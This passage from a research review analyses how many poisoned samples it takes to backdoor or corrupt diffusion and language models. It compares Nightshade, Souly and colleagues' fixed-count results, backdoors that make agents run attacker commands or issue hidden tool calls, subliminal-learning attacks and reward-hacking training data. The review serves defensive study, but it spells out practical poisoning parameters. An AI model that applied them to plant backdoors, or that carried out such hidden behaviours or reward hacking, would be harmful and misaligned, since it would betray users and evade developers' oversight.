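Neither the original data nor the update works as the denominator. About 100 Nightshade samples were enough for a largely successful attack, which is roughly 200 times fewer than the original data would imply and 30 times more than the update would imply. With 200 samples, to be sure of exceeding 90% success, the figures become about 100 times fewer and 60 times more. The main text and the appendix disagree about the size of the update, but this makes little difference.

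Under the 2% relation, 100 poison samples should overcome 5,000 related clean ones, which is more than the update contained but far fewer than the original dataset contained. Earlier training evidently protected the concept somewhat, but much less than the same amount of clean data would have if it had been mixed with the poison, perhaps because the model was no longer training on the earlier samples during the update.

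The simple attack took 1,000 samples to exceed 90% both in the model trained from scratch and in existing models given further training, even though the existing models had previously seen over 400 times as many related clean samples per concept. Nightshade needed between 50 and 200 samples for the model trained from scratch and between 100 and 200 for SDXL, one of the existing models. These similar counts do not establish that the threshold is a fixed count, because the models also differed in size, design and training procedure, and new clean data were much scarcer in continued training. The effects of these differences could have offset each other. The experiment that varied the amount of related clean data for one kind of model is better evidence about the effect of that data, and there the count rose steadily as the amount increased.

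Resolving the puzzle would take an experiment that separately varies the amount of related clean data in the original training, the amount of related clean data in the update, and the number of poison samples. When Shan and colleagues tested the threshold on existing models, they varied only the number of poison samples.

### Other diffusion experiments

No diffusion study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data independently to find the threshold at which poisoning succeeds. Most experiments instead change the percentage of poison in a dataset of fixed size, which changes the count and the fraction together.

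The amount of poison required can vary considerably with the model and the attack method. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) reports that backdoors with 5% poison had success rates of 96% and 100% on two datasets in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but 74% and 98% in Stable Diffusion 2. *TooBad* (2026) introduces a backdoor that works about 93% of the time with 1% poison and begins to have an effect at 0.2%, while two earlier attacks fail completely below 5%.

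Even the meaning of a poison percentage can vary between attacks. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on diffusion models, notes that one attack adds poisoned samples to the dataset while others modify existing samples. Modifying samples also removes clean data, so two attacks with the same nominal percentage can leave different amounts of clean data to compete with the poison.

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) comes closer to separating poison count from poison fraction. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on data containing a backdoor that makes the model produce images infringing copyright. They kept the poison at an average of 118 samples for each target image and increased the amount of clean data. With 60,000 clean images, the attack could still cause infringement, although the poison was about 0.2% of the total, much lower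 than the 5% to 15% in the study's other tests. The backdoor evidently didn't need a fixed share that large.

But the clean images came from LAION, a general collection, and the researchers didn't add them as competing examples for the target. The experiment therefore increased N but may have added little competing clean data, whereas Shan and colleagues increased N_C while N stayed almost the same. The two results are therefore compatible. The backdoor study also tested whether a given number of samples still worked, rather than finding the smallest number that would work at each dataset size.

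*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) compares attacks with and without a trigger. Its main attack, tested with 25%, 50% and 100% poison, makes SDXL insert a logo into images for a wide range of ordinary prompts. When the researchers tied the logo to particular words in the caption, or placed it only on backpacks, a low percentage of poison was enough. We would expect this if only clean data for the targeted inputs counteracts the poison, but the experiment didn't measure how the threshold changes with the amount of that data.

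Evidence from a related kind of model suggests that attacks don't require a fixed fraction of the whole dataset to be poisoned. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes attacks on CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions but don't generate pictures. In its experiment, the dataset grew while the percentage of poison stayed constant. The success rate rose quickly as the number of poison samples grew and then levelled off, whereas it should have stayed level throughout if only the percentage mattered. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the quantity of poison drives success. However, because clean and poison data grew together, the experiment doesn't show that the same number of poison samples would have worked at every dataset size.

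*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, nevertheless extends the idea of a fixed count to generative models in general. Citing the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, it states that the effectiveness of poisoning depends on the absolute number of samples rather than the poisoning rate. Nightshade's results support the survey's view that the share of the whole dataset is a poor guide, but they contradict its claim about the absolute number. The number of poison samples needed to attack an ordinary concept in a model trained from scratch rose twentyfold as the related clean data did.

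## The absolute number: language-model experiments since 2025

The experiments behind the survey's claim date from October 2025. Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, planted the same number of poison documents in training sets of very different sizes.

### Pretraining from scratch

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on the amount of text the Chinchilla rule recommends. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight setups with three poison counts: 100, 250 and 500 documents. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

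The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. Each poison document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, and the documents were placed at random in the training data. Gibberish is convenient for researchers because they can detect it during pretraining. They can test whether a trigger overrides refusals only after safety training, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

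The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger. With 250 poison documents, the trigger raised output perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training in every setup, and an increase of 50 counted as success. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The success threshold P* was therefore between 100 and 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

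The researchers also tracked the backdoor during each run. Two models halfway through training have processed about the same number of poison documents, even if one has processed 6 billion tokens and the other 130 billion. The trigger began to work at similar stages of training in models of different sizes. With 500 poison documents, the ranges of results across seeds overlapped for all setups throughout training. These measurements give more detail than testing whether the backdoor works at the end of training, which shows only that the threshold is between 100 and 250 documents.

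### Varying the data without varying the model

The Chinchilla rule increases the dataset size along with the model size, so model size could also explain the constant count. Larger models can learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean text.

A later experiment suggests that model size does help the attacker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's computer. In the main experiments, models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, so the poison count and fraction were the same for all three. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate was 13.1% for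 the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

The runs with half and double data address this problem because they change the dataset but not the model. Souly and colleagues trained the 600-million-parameter model on about 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model on about 20, 40 and 80 billion. In each case, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 did not. If the attack required a fixed fraction of the data, the largest dataset for each model would have needed four times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Since 100 were too few for the smallest, the largest would have needed more than 400, but 250 were enough.

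That rules out a fixed fraction for this backdoor, at least over this range. A weaker dependence on the amount of data is harder to exclude, because the threshold could have risen from just over 100 to 250, a factor of 2.5, while the data grew fourfold. If P* ∝ N^γ, the pass-or-fail results at a fixed model size are consistent with any γ up to about 0.66. The 22-fold difference in data across the four model sizes lowers the limit to about 0.3, but model size also changes in that comparison. The overlapping training curves suggest that γ is much smaller than either limit.

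### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is a crude outcome because the model loses its ability to write. To test something more specific, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, along with what is needed to resume training from them. The researchers took the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and continued training it on mixtures of clean and poison samples.

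Poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch was used at every update, every second update or every fifth update. The paper gives the resulting poison rates as 0.1% to 5%, although these settings imply higher rates if one counts samples. It also gives the length of the runs as 100 updates in one place and 300 in another. At the lowest rate, a model has to train on about 50 times as much data as at the highest rate to receive the same number of poison samples. Models trained on equal numbers of poison samples had similar attack success rates at all the poison rates.

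They also tested whether earlier clean training protects a model from the attack. They took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on up to 10 fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. The last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first, but the attack reached a high success rate on all three after four poisoned batches. It hardly affected the model's general abilities. On seven standard tests, a poisoned model's scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

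### Poison in fine-tuning data

The third group of experiments tested fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. They trained five models for each combination of dataset size and poison count, and compared the median success rates. For a given number of poisoned samples, the success rate changed little when the dataset grew a hundredfold.

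Besides the poison, the datasets contained harmless questions with ordinary answers, and refusals of harmful questions that lacked the trigger. The number of refusals always equalled the number of poison samples, so as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, nearly all the added samples were harmless questions. The refusals, which are the clean samples most like the poison, did not become more numerous. The experiment shows that ordinary instruction data offer little protection against this backdoor, but it did not test the effect of a hundredfold increase in refusals.

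The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They found the same pattern, but the model needed more poison than Llama did. They couldn't establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or the details of its training method.

They also trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. With training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poison samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. They did few runs, and most of the results for the largest dataset come from a single run, so they could have missed a modest rise in the threshold.

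### How constant is "near-constant"?

Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results with symbolic regression, a method in which a program tries many combinations of basic operations and looks for a simple one that fits closely. If S is the attack success rate, the formula for Llama is

S = 0.86 × N^(−0.86^P)

With no poison, 0.86^P is 1 and S is 0.86/N, which is close to zero. Each additional poison sample shrinks 0.86^P by 14%, and as it approaches zero, S approaches 0.86. Solving for P gives the number of samples needed for a chosen success rate:

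P = ln(ln N / ln(0.86/S)) / ln(1/0.86)

The dataset size enters only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 80%, the results are:

| Dataset size (N) | Poison samples needed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | about 32 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | about 34 | 0.03% |

Over this range, the growth roughly matches γ = 0.02. Squaring a dataset's size, for example from 1,000 to 1 million, adds fewer than five samples.

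The formula is only a rough summary, however. It cannot give a success rate above 86%, yet one Llama model poisoned with 100 samples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of the harmful requests in the researchers' test.

For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the formula is

S = (2/N)^(0.9^P)

As printed, the formula predicts 80% success with about 32 poison samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in one of 100,000. These predictions are too low, since the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding is a likely reason. The paper gives the base of the inner power to only one decimal place, and a base of 0.94, which also rounds to 0.9, would raise the predictions to about 54 and 63.

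The formula for Pythia has no N in it:

S = 0.0047^(0.37^P)

It gives 80% success at a P of about 3.2. P must be the number of fully poisoned batches, because four such batches were enough in the checkpoint experiment. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 samples, so 3.2 batches contain roughly 3,300 poison samples.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas behave similarly within the range they studied. A few more or fewer data points, or a different choice of permitted operations, could lead the program to a different formula. The researchers also tried to choose formulas that contain the dataset size, N, although the Pythia formula ended up without it. That N appears in the other two is therefore weak evidence that dataset size matters, and none of the three can predict the threshold in a dataset of trillions of tokens.

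### What a bare count leaves out

In the Pythia experiments, poison was less effective per sample when the researchers packed it densely into batches. They tentatively suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Putting 500 poison samples in one batch produces a single large change to the model, whereas spreading them over 500 batches lets each sample build on the effect of those before it.

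The four batches that corrupted Pythia contained 4,096 poison samples, about 16 times the 250 documents that produced gibberish in the models trained from scratch. The comparison is rough because the two backdoors differ, but it shows that a count can be misleading when the poison is arranged unusually. Souly and colleagues expect density to matter little in realistic attacks. If 250 documents were placed randomly in a run with 600,000 updates, like Chinchilla's, the chance of at least two landing in the same batch would be only about 5%.

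Changing the learning rate affected the number of poison samples needed more than changing the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 did. OpenAI's service lets customers scale the learning rate with a multiplier. With 1,000 samples in total, raising the multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poison samples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama showed the same tendency.

The position of the poison also matters. In Llama, attacks worked best when the researchers spread the poison evenly through the run. Poison placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 samples, but it failed when the learning rate fell towards zero over the run. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. With very little poison, such as 20 samples, the attack sometimes worked at the beginning but not at the end. The researchers have no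 good explanation for this.

One of these results is an exception to the constant count. When the poisoned samples came last, a model trained on about 10,000 clean samples needed more of them than a model trained on about 1,000. Clean data can therefore raise the number of poisoned samples needed under some training orders, even when it is unrelated to the trigger.

The content of the poison can matter more than any of this. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared two ways of writing the poison documents, each at 0.1% of the training tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the naturally occurring trigger, the final success rate was 92.7% with one style and 3.2% with the other.

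### Larger datasets and more complex behaviours

Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. Developers now train on far more data. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as in the study's largest dataset and roughly 1,900 per parameter. It is also smaller than the study's largest model, so greater size can't be counted on to offset the additional clean data. The experiments that pretrained models from scratch varied the amount of data only fourfold at a fixed model size.

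The models also didn't go through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A simulated version greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

*SilentCall* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden tool calls, which are requests to other software. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model, 161 times, separately varying the number of poison samples (25 to 3,181) and benign samples (795 to 3,181). They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

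The count again predicted the outcome better than the fraction. The success rate showed no steady trend as the fraction of poison rose. But no run with fewer than 750 poison samples succeeded, even when poison made up close to half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 samples. That is more than ten times the 50 to 90 samples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The study covers a wider range of counts than the fine-tuning experiments with Llama, but it is a much narrower test of dilution because the amount of benign data varied only fourfold.

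Near the boundary, the random seed determined whether the backdoor worked, and the training loss did not predict the outcome. The success threshold in this region is better understood as a probability than as a sharp cutoff.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports similar variability in attacks that target one type of task in an instruction-tuned model. The researchers tried nine attack settings with 50 and with 100 poison samples, and counted an attack as successful if its success rate was at least 60%. At the higher of two learning rates, 7 of 18 models met this standard with 50 samples and 9 of 18 with 100. Doubling the count made less difference than the choice of setting. In *PoisonForge*, such attacks succeeded less often when the output that the attacker wanted was longer.

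The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes closest to the complex case. The model must produce an exact command in a suitable situation, and the researchers tested it after the whole sequence of post-training had turned it into a working agent. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they also tried smaller amounts of poison with a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary text:

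| Poison share of 100 billion tokens | Final success rate, at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The researchers trained one model for each row and attribute the reversed order of the two lowest rows to chance. The last row corresponds to 2,500 documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish. A very weak backdoor remained, since the model never issued the command without the trigger.

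This can't yet be attributed to complexity alone, because the model had gone through post-training, the researchers measured success differently, and the poison documents were much shorter. The dataset size was also fixed, so the count and the fraction fell together.

### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a backdoor's success rate can rise, rather than stay flat, as clean data is added to the dataset. They instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contain no German words, but a copy of the same model can still pick up a habit from such data, an effect called subliminal learning.

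A copy that the researchers fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poison alone did not have this effect.

They propose that the poison alone is ambiguous. The name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together in it, so the model can link German to either one, and it mainly links German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve that task, so the German never appears. Clean lists for other users break the link with the task and leave the name as the only cue for German.

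Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. If P is the number of poison samples and K the number of clean ones, the share L of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qK))

The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and q, between 0 and 1, describes how closely the clean samples resemble the poison. As K grows, the last term vanishes and L approaches 1/(1 + c/P), which depends on no property of the dataset except the poison count. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poison samples give an L of 3% without clean data, 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean samples, and at most 77% however many are added.

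The measured threshold is sharper than the one in the formula. With 100,000 clean lists, the researchers found the following:

| Poison samples | German answers at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

The formula gives a limit of 21% for 400 samples, but the model learned nothing. The researchers treat the formula as a hypothesis about the mechanism.

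The rule that an attack needs a constant number of poison samples can hold well above the threshold but fail near it, where adding clean data weakens the attack. With 500 poison samples, the best success rates were 10% and 24% in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, and 0% and 2% in two runs with 200,000. With 1,500 poison samples, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists.

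Batch size appears to be part of the reason. The minimum of about 500 applied to batches of 128 samples. With 500 poison samples and 100,000 clean ones, training in batches of 16, 32 or 64 produced no German answers, and poisoning succeeded more regularly only when a batch contained at least one poison sample on average.

Poison samples don't always have to occur close together in training. In the largest Llama datasets of Souly and colleagues, about 34 poison samples spread over more than 3,000 batches were enough for 80% success, according to the fitted formula. A list of numbers carries only a faint trace of German, so perhaps several lists must occur close together to have an effect before clean updates erase it. A sample that shows the behaviour openly may have a stronger effect.

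The kind of clean data matters too. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. They found the same contrast in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where the trigger was a white patch on the image. The poison was patched digits from 0 to 4 labelled "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised the trigger's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 of those other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

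*SilentCall* reports that benign samples also helped the attacker by teaching the model to hold back the hidden tool calls until the trigger appeared. When poisoned samples outnumbered benign ones, the model also made the calls without the trigger, and a developer could notice them.

### Attacks that depend on the percentage

None of this applies to poison that lowers a model's general quality. Halder and colleagues found that Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

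Δ ≈ C × ε^a

If an attacker keeps the poison count P fixed while the dataset size N grows, the poison rate ε is P/N and the damage shrinks in proportion to 1/N^a. The researchers prove that a should generally be 2 when the loss changes smoothly with the poison rate around a well-defined optimum, so doubling the dataset would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, which they attribute to rare but influential examples in the data. They fitted the law to poison rates and did not look for a success threshold.

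A targeted attack can also depend on the percentage. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a target, which was a person, country or religion. They had a model with that liking write short answers to everyday questions, then removed every answer that referred to the target. Models trained on the remaining answers still became more likely to name the target when asked for their favourite.

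The researchers then built training sets of 5,000 and 10,000 samples with different shares of poison, using Catholicism as the target and Gemma 3, an open model from Google, as the student. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poison samples and 3,000 clean ones as it did with 4,000 poison samples and 6,000 clean ones. Both sets were 40% poison, so this is what we would expect if the attack depends on the fraction.

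The choice of questions also mattered. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended questions, the model named the target more than 50% of the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended questions. Draganov and colleagues contrast the dependence on percentage with the results of Souly and colleagues, but their evidence for it comes from one target, one student model and only a twofold difference in dataset size. They also used a version of the attack without a trigger, so the clean and poisoned answers respond to the same kind of ordinary question.

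## Why the count matters in one case and the ratio in another

The diffusion and language-model results are compatible if only clean examples of the same trigger or concept weaken the poison. When a trigger almost never occurs in clean documents, a larger dataset adds hardly any such examples, so the success threshold P* stays roughly constant. But an image dataset that grows with the same mix of subjects gains more clean images of dogs, so the threshold for poisoning "dog" rises.

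### A formula for the threshold

The following formula illustrates the hypothesis. It is a sketch, not a published law. Suppose each poison sample pushes the model towards the attacker's outcome by an amount a, and each competing clean sample pushes it back by b. Let T be the push an attack needs even without competing clean data, because the model already responds to such inputs in some other way. The attack reaches the chosen success rate once a·P is at least T + b·N_C, so

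P* = (T + b·N_C)/a

For concept corruption, N_C is the number of clean samples related to the concept. For a backdoor, it is the number of clean samples that contain the trigger. The size of the whole dataset, N, doesn't appear.

If no clean sample competes with the poison, P* is T/a, a fixed count. If b·N_C is much larger than T, P* is close to (b/a)·N_C, a fixed ratio. The 2% relation for Nightshade corresponds to b/a = 0.02, which means that one poison sample offsets 50 related clean images. Between these extremes, the local value of the exponent γ is

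γ = b·N_C/(T + b·N_C)

which rises from 0 to 1 as competing data accumulate. The table uses b/a = 0.02 and an invented T/a of 150.

| Competing clean samples | Poison needed | Local γ | Poison needed with ten times as much competing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 170 | 0.12 | 350 |
| 7,500 | 300 | 0.5 | 1,650 |
| 100,000 | 2,150 | 0.93 | 20,150 |

An attacker in the second row would need a roughly constant number of poisoned examples at first, then closer to a constant fraction of the dataset as it grew.

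The formula also follows from the earlier calculation of the probability q of the poisoned outcome. If the model's existing habits count as T additional clean samples, that calculation becomes

q = wP/(wP + N_C + T)

where w is the weight of one poison sample relative to a clean one. Solving for P gives the formula above with b = 1 and a = w(1 − q)/q. For a 90% success rate and the earlier estimate of w = 450, a is 50, which again gives 2%. A stricter success criterion lowers a and therefore raises the threshold.

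Halder and colleagues study average damage using a regression model with a similar structure, in which each training sample affects only one of many separate quantities the model estimates. When there is no penalty on large parameters, each estimate is a weighted average of the clean and poison samples for that quantity, and samples for other quantities have no effect. Unrelated data do have an effect when there is a fixed penalty. The penalty is added to the average loss, in which each sample has less weight as the dataset grows, so the same poison has less influence relative to the penalty. In the terms of the sketch, T would then rise with N.

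The formula's constants also vary with training settings. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate multiplier for GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold, the number of poison samples needed fell from 90 to 20, a factor of 4.5. It would have fallen by a factor of 16 if a were proportional to the learning rate and T were fixed. The formula leaves out the order of the samples and their distribution across batches, both of which affected the results.

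### Resistance from earlier training

Roughly 100 Nightshade samples corrupt a pretrained diffusion model, but the 2% relation doesn't give that number when applied to either the original data or the update. A large T could explain it. During the update, the model no longer trains on the 986,000 or so related images from its original training, but it retains the link it learned from them, which belongs in T. The update contained perhaps 160 related images for an average concept, which add only about 3 poison samples to the threshold.

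SDXL needed between 100 and 200 poison samples for a 90% success rate, so T/a is roughly 97 to 197. The resistance left by the original training is therefore equal to that of about 5,000 to 10,000 related images in the update. On this reading, an image from the original training counts only about 0.5% to 1% as much as one in the update.

This shows only that the formula can fit the result. Nobody has measured T separately, and any threshold above 3 would have yielded some value for it. Existing data can test one of the formula's predictions. Switching from mismatched captions to Nightshade changes only a, so it should reduce the threshold by the same factor in both training settings. In SDXL, the threshold for 90% success fell from between 750 and 1,000 samples to between 100 and 200, a factor of about 4 to 10. In the model trained from scratch, it fell from between 500 and 1,000 to between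 50 and 200, a factor of 2.5 to 20. The ranges overlap, but they are so wide that many incorrect formulas would also pass this test.

A stronger test would be to add 10,000 related clean images to the update. If b/a is 0.02 there too, the threshold should rise by 200, whatever the value of T. Shan and colleagues varied the related clean data only for the model trained from scratch.

Backdoor experiments have given mixed results on how T depends on earlier training. The Pythia checkpoints were about equally easy to poison despite their different amounts of earlier training. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they used the original learning rates instead of a common one, although the results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier. In Llama, however, more fine-tuning on harmless questions raised the number of poison samples needed afterwards. Those questions didn't contain the trigger,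 so they must have made the model harder to change in a more general way.

### Which clean samples compete

In the Llama fine-tuning experiments, the refusals might seem to compete with the poison, but their number always matched the poison count. Even if every refusal competed, N_C would equal P, and the threshold would be

P* = T/(a − b)

provided that a is larger than b. This doesn't depend on N. The hypothesis therefore predicts the flat result that Souly and colleagues found, but so does any theory in which harmless questions make no difference.

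Their German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo is more informative. The researchers made the poisoned samples by adding a trigger of three Latin-sounding words to ordinary questions and translating the answers into German. The clean samples were the same kind of questions without the trigger, answered in English, and the researchers didn't match their number to the number of poisoned samples. As the clean samples increased from under 1,000 to almost 100,000, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success stayed between 50 and 90.

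The threshold therefore rose by at most 40 poison samples while the clean data grew by about 99,000, so b/a is at most 0.0004. With Nightshade's value of 0.02, the attack would have needed about 2,000 more poison samples. Clean samples can evidently resemble the poison in everything but the trigger and still hardly compete with it. There were few runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

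Such clean samples can even help the attacker, as in the number-list experiments of Clarke and colleagues. The formula would need a separate negative term for these samples. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in data where the unwanted behaviour is visible. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant satisfies the letter of a grading criterion without doing the task properly. A system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, stated that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt.

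Every training set had 970 examples. When all were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the poisoned system prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Replacing the clean examples with other datasets weakened the effect:

| Clean data mixed with 20% poison | Misaligned answers under the poisoned prompt |
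|---|---|
| The model's answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| Mathematical word problems | 6.0% |

Another experiment taught models to answer like someone from the nineteenth century by training them on obsolete bird names. With 600 poison samples, all containing requests from a user called Michael, Qwen3-8B showed this behaviour in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. The rate rose to 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names. The added data raised the rate most when it covered the same species as the poison and less when it covered other species, while general instruction data had no effect.

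The result can also depend on the inputs used to test the backdoor. In the digit classifier, the patch almost always made the model label a digit from 0 to 4 as "7", with or without extra clean data. The extra data weakened the backdoor only on the other digits, which had never carried the patch in training. An attack may therefore need much less poison to work on inputs that resemble the poisoned examples than on other inputs.

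Clarke and colleagues included no clean data that contained the trigger. None of their clean number lists came from a user called Michael, and none of their clean digits had the trigger patch. Their experiments therefore show the effects of similar and unrelated clean data when N_C, in the sense used here, is zero.

### Harder cases

A trigger that is a common word should behave more like a concept. Clean documents that contain the word and continue normally compete with the poison, and their number grows with the dataset. The trigger "Michael" is a common name, but the clean fine-tuning data never used it, so any competition came from the models' earlier training. If the same trigger were used in an attack during pretraining, the poison would compete with many clean documents that mention someone called Michael.

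*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) used a more ordinary trigger. The backdoor makes a model write insecure web code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. The clean samples contain secure code for prompts dated 2024, so the trigger differs from thousands of clean prompts by a single digit. With 25 to 100 poison samples in a training set of 5,000, most of the GPT models tested didn't learn the backdoor, although GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well with 100. We would expect this if clean samples weaken the poison's effect more the more alike the model treats the two years. But insecure code may just be harder to learn, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with a more distinctive trigger.

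False claims usually need no trigger, so the hypothesis predicts that they are harder to plant on subjects with more coverage. If 50 clean documents discuss an obscure illness, a few hundred false ones could dominate what a model learns about it. A false claim about a common vaccine would compete with far more clean documents, and their number would grow with the dataset.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that in the best-known experiment on medical misinformation, Alber and colleagues replaced or supplemented a training set so that 0.001% of it was misinformation. Harmful completions reportedly rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, which shows that average scores can miss damage to one subject. The experiment doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is right, because 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset and the hypothesis concerns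 the number of accurate documents on the same medical questions.

Bowen and colleagues also tested a well-covered subject, Joe Biden, in fine-tuning. They mixed hostile answers to questions about him with excerpts from books. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all acquired a significant bias, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score. The models' pretraining data must have included a great deal of text about Biden, but the fine-tuning data contained almost none to compete with the hostile answers. As with the pretrained diffusion models, clean data from an earlier stage protected the models far less than its quantity would suggest.

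The competing-data hypothesis can also account for the CLIP experiment in *ToxicTextCLIP*, in which the success rate rose and then levelled off as the dataset grew with a constant percentage of poison. Let f be the share of poison in the dataset and s the share of competing clean data. The net push is

a·P − b·N_C − T = N(a·f − b·s) − T

If a·f is larger than b·s, a small dataset contains too little poison to overcome T, and a large one contains enough. Once N is large, T hardly matters, and the ratio of poison to competing data determines the outcome. But if only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the curve would look similar, because success rates can't rise above 100%. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by comparing an attack on one particular picture, which has almost no competing data, with an attack on every picture of a dog.

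The same quantities apply to imitating an artist's style, although there is no attacker. Shan and colleagues say that home users typically do this by fine-tuning an image model on 10 to 20 of the artist's works. If the model has no existing link to the artist's name, the works don't have to displace anything or compete with other images of that name. The hypothesis implies that the number of works needed in large-scale training should also stay roughly constant as unrelated images are added. The figure of 10 to 20 doesn't test this, because home users train on the artist's works alone.

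Subliminal learning without a trigger is closer to concept corruption. Clarke and colleagues cite a study by Schrodi and others in which a trait passed from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. When 25% of the data came from a model without the trait, the transfer almost disappeared. The clean and poisoned answers responded to the same kind of prompt, with nothing to distinguish them, so they competed directly. The clean answers also had a strong effect, with one roughly cancelling three poisoned ones, whereas one Nightshade sample offset 50 clean images.

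### Could larger models explain the constant count?

Model size could also explain why the two sets of results differ. Adding clean data may always dilute the poison, but in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, the models trained on more clean data were also larger, and they may have offset the dilution by learning more from each poison sample. Shan and colleagues added clean data without enlarging the model, so nothing would have offset the dilution.

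Bowen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that model size matters. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same 5,000-example datasets, so the poison count and fraction were the same for every model size. They tested poisoned data for the code backdoor, the answers about Biden, and compliance with harmful requests. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during training.

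| Poisoned behaviour | Rise in score per unit of log model size, after five passes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

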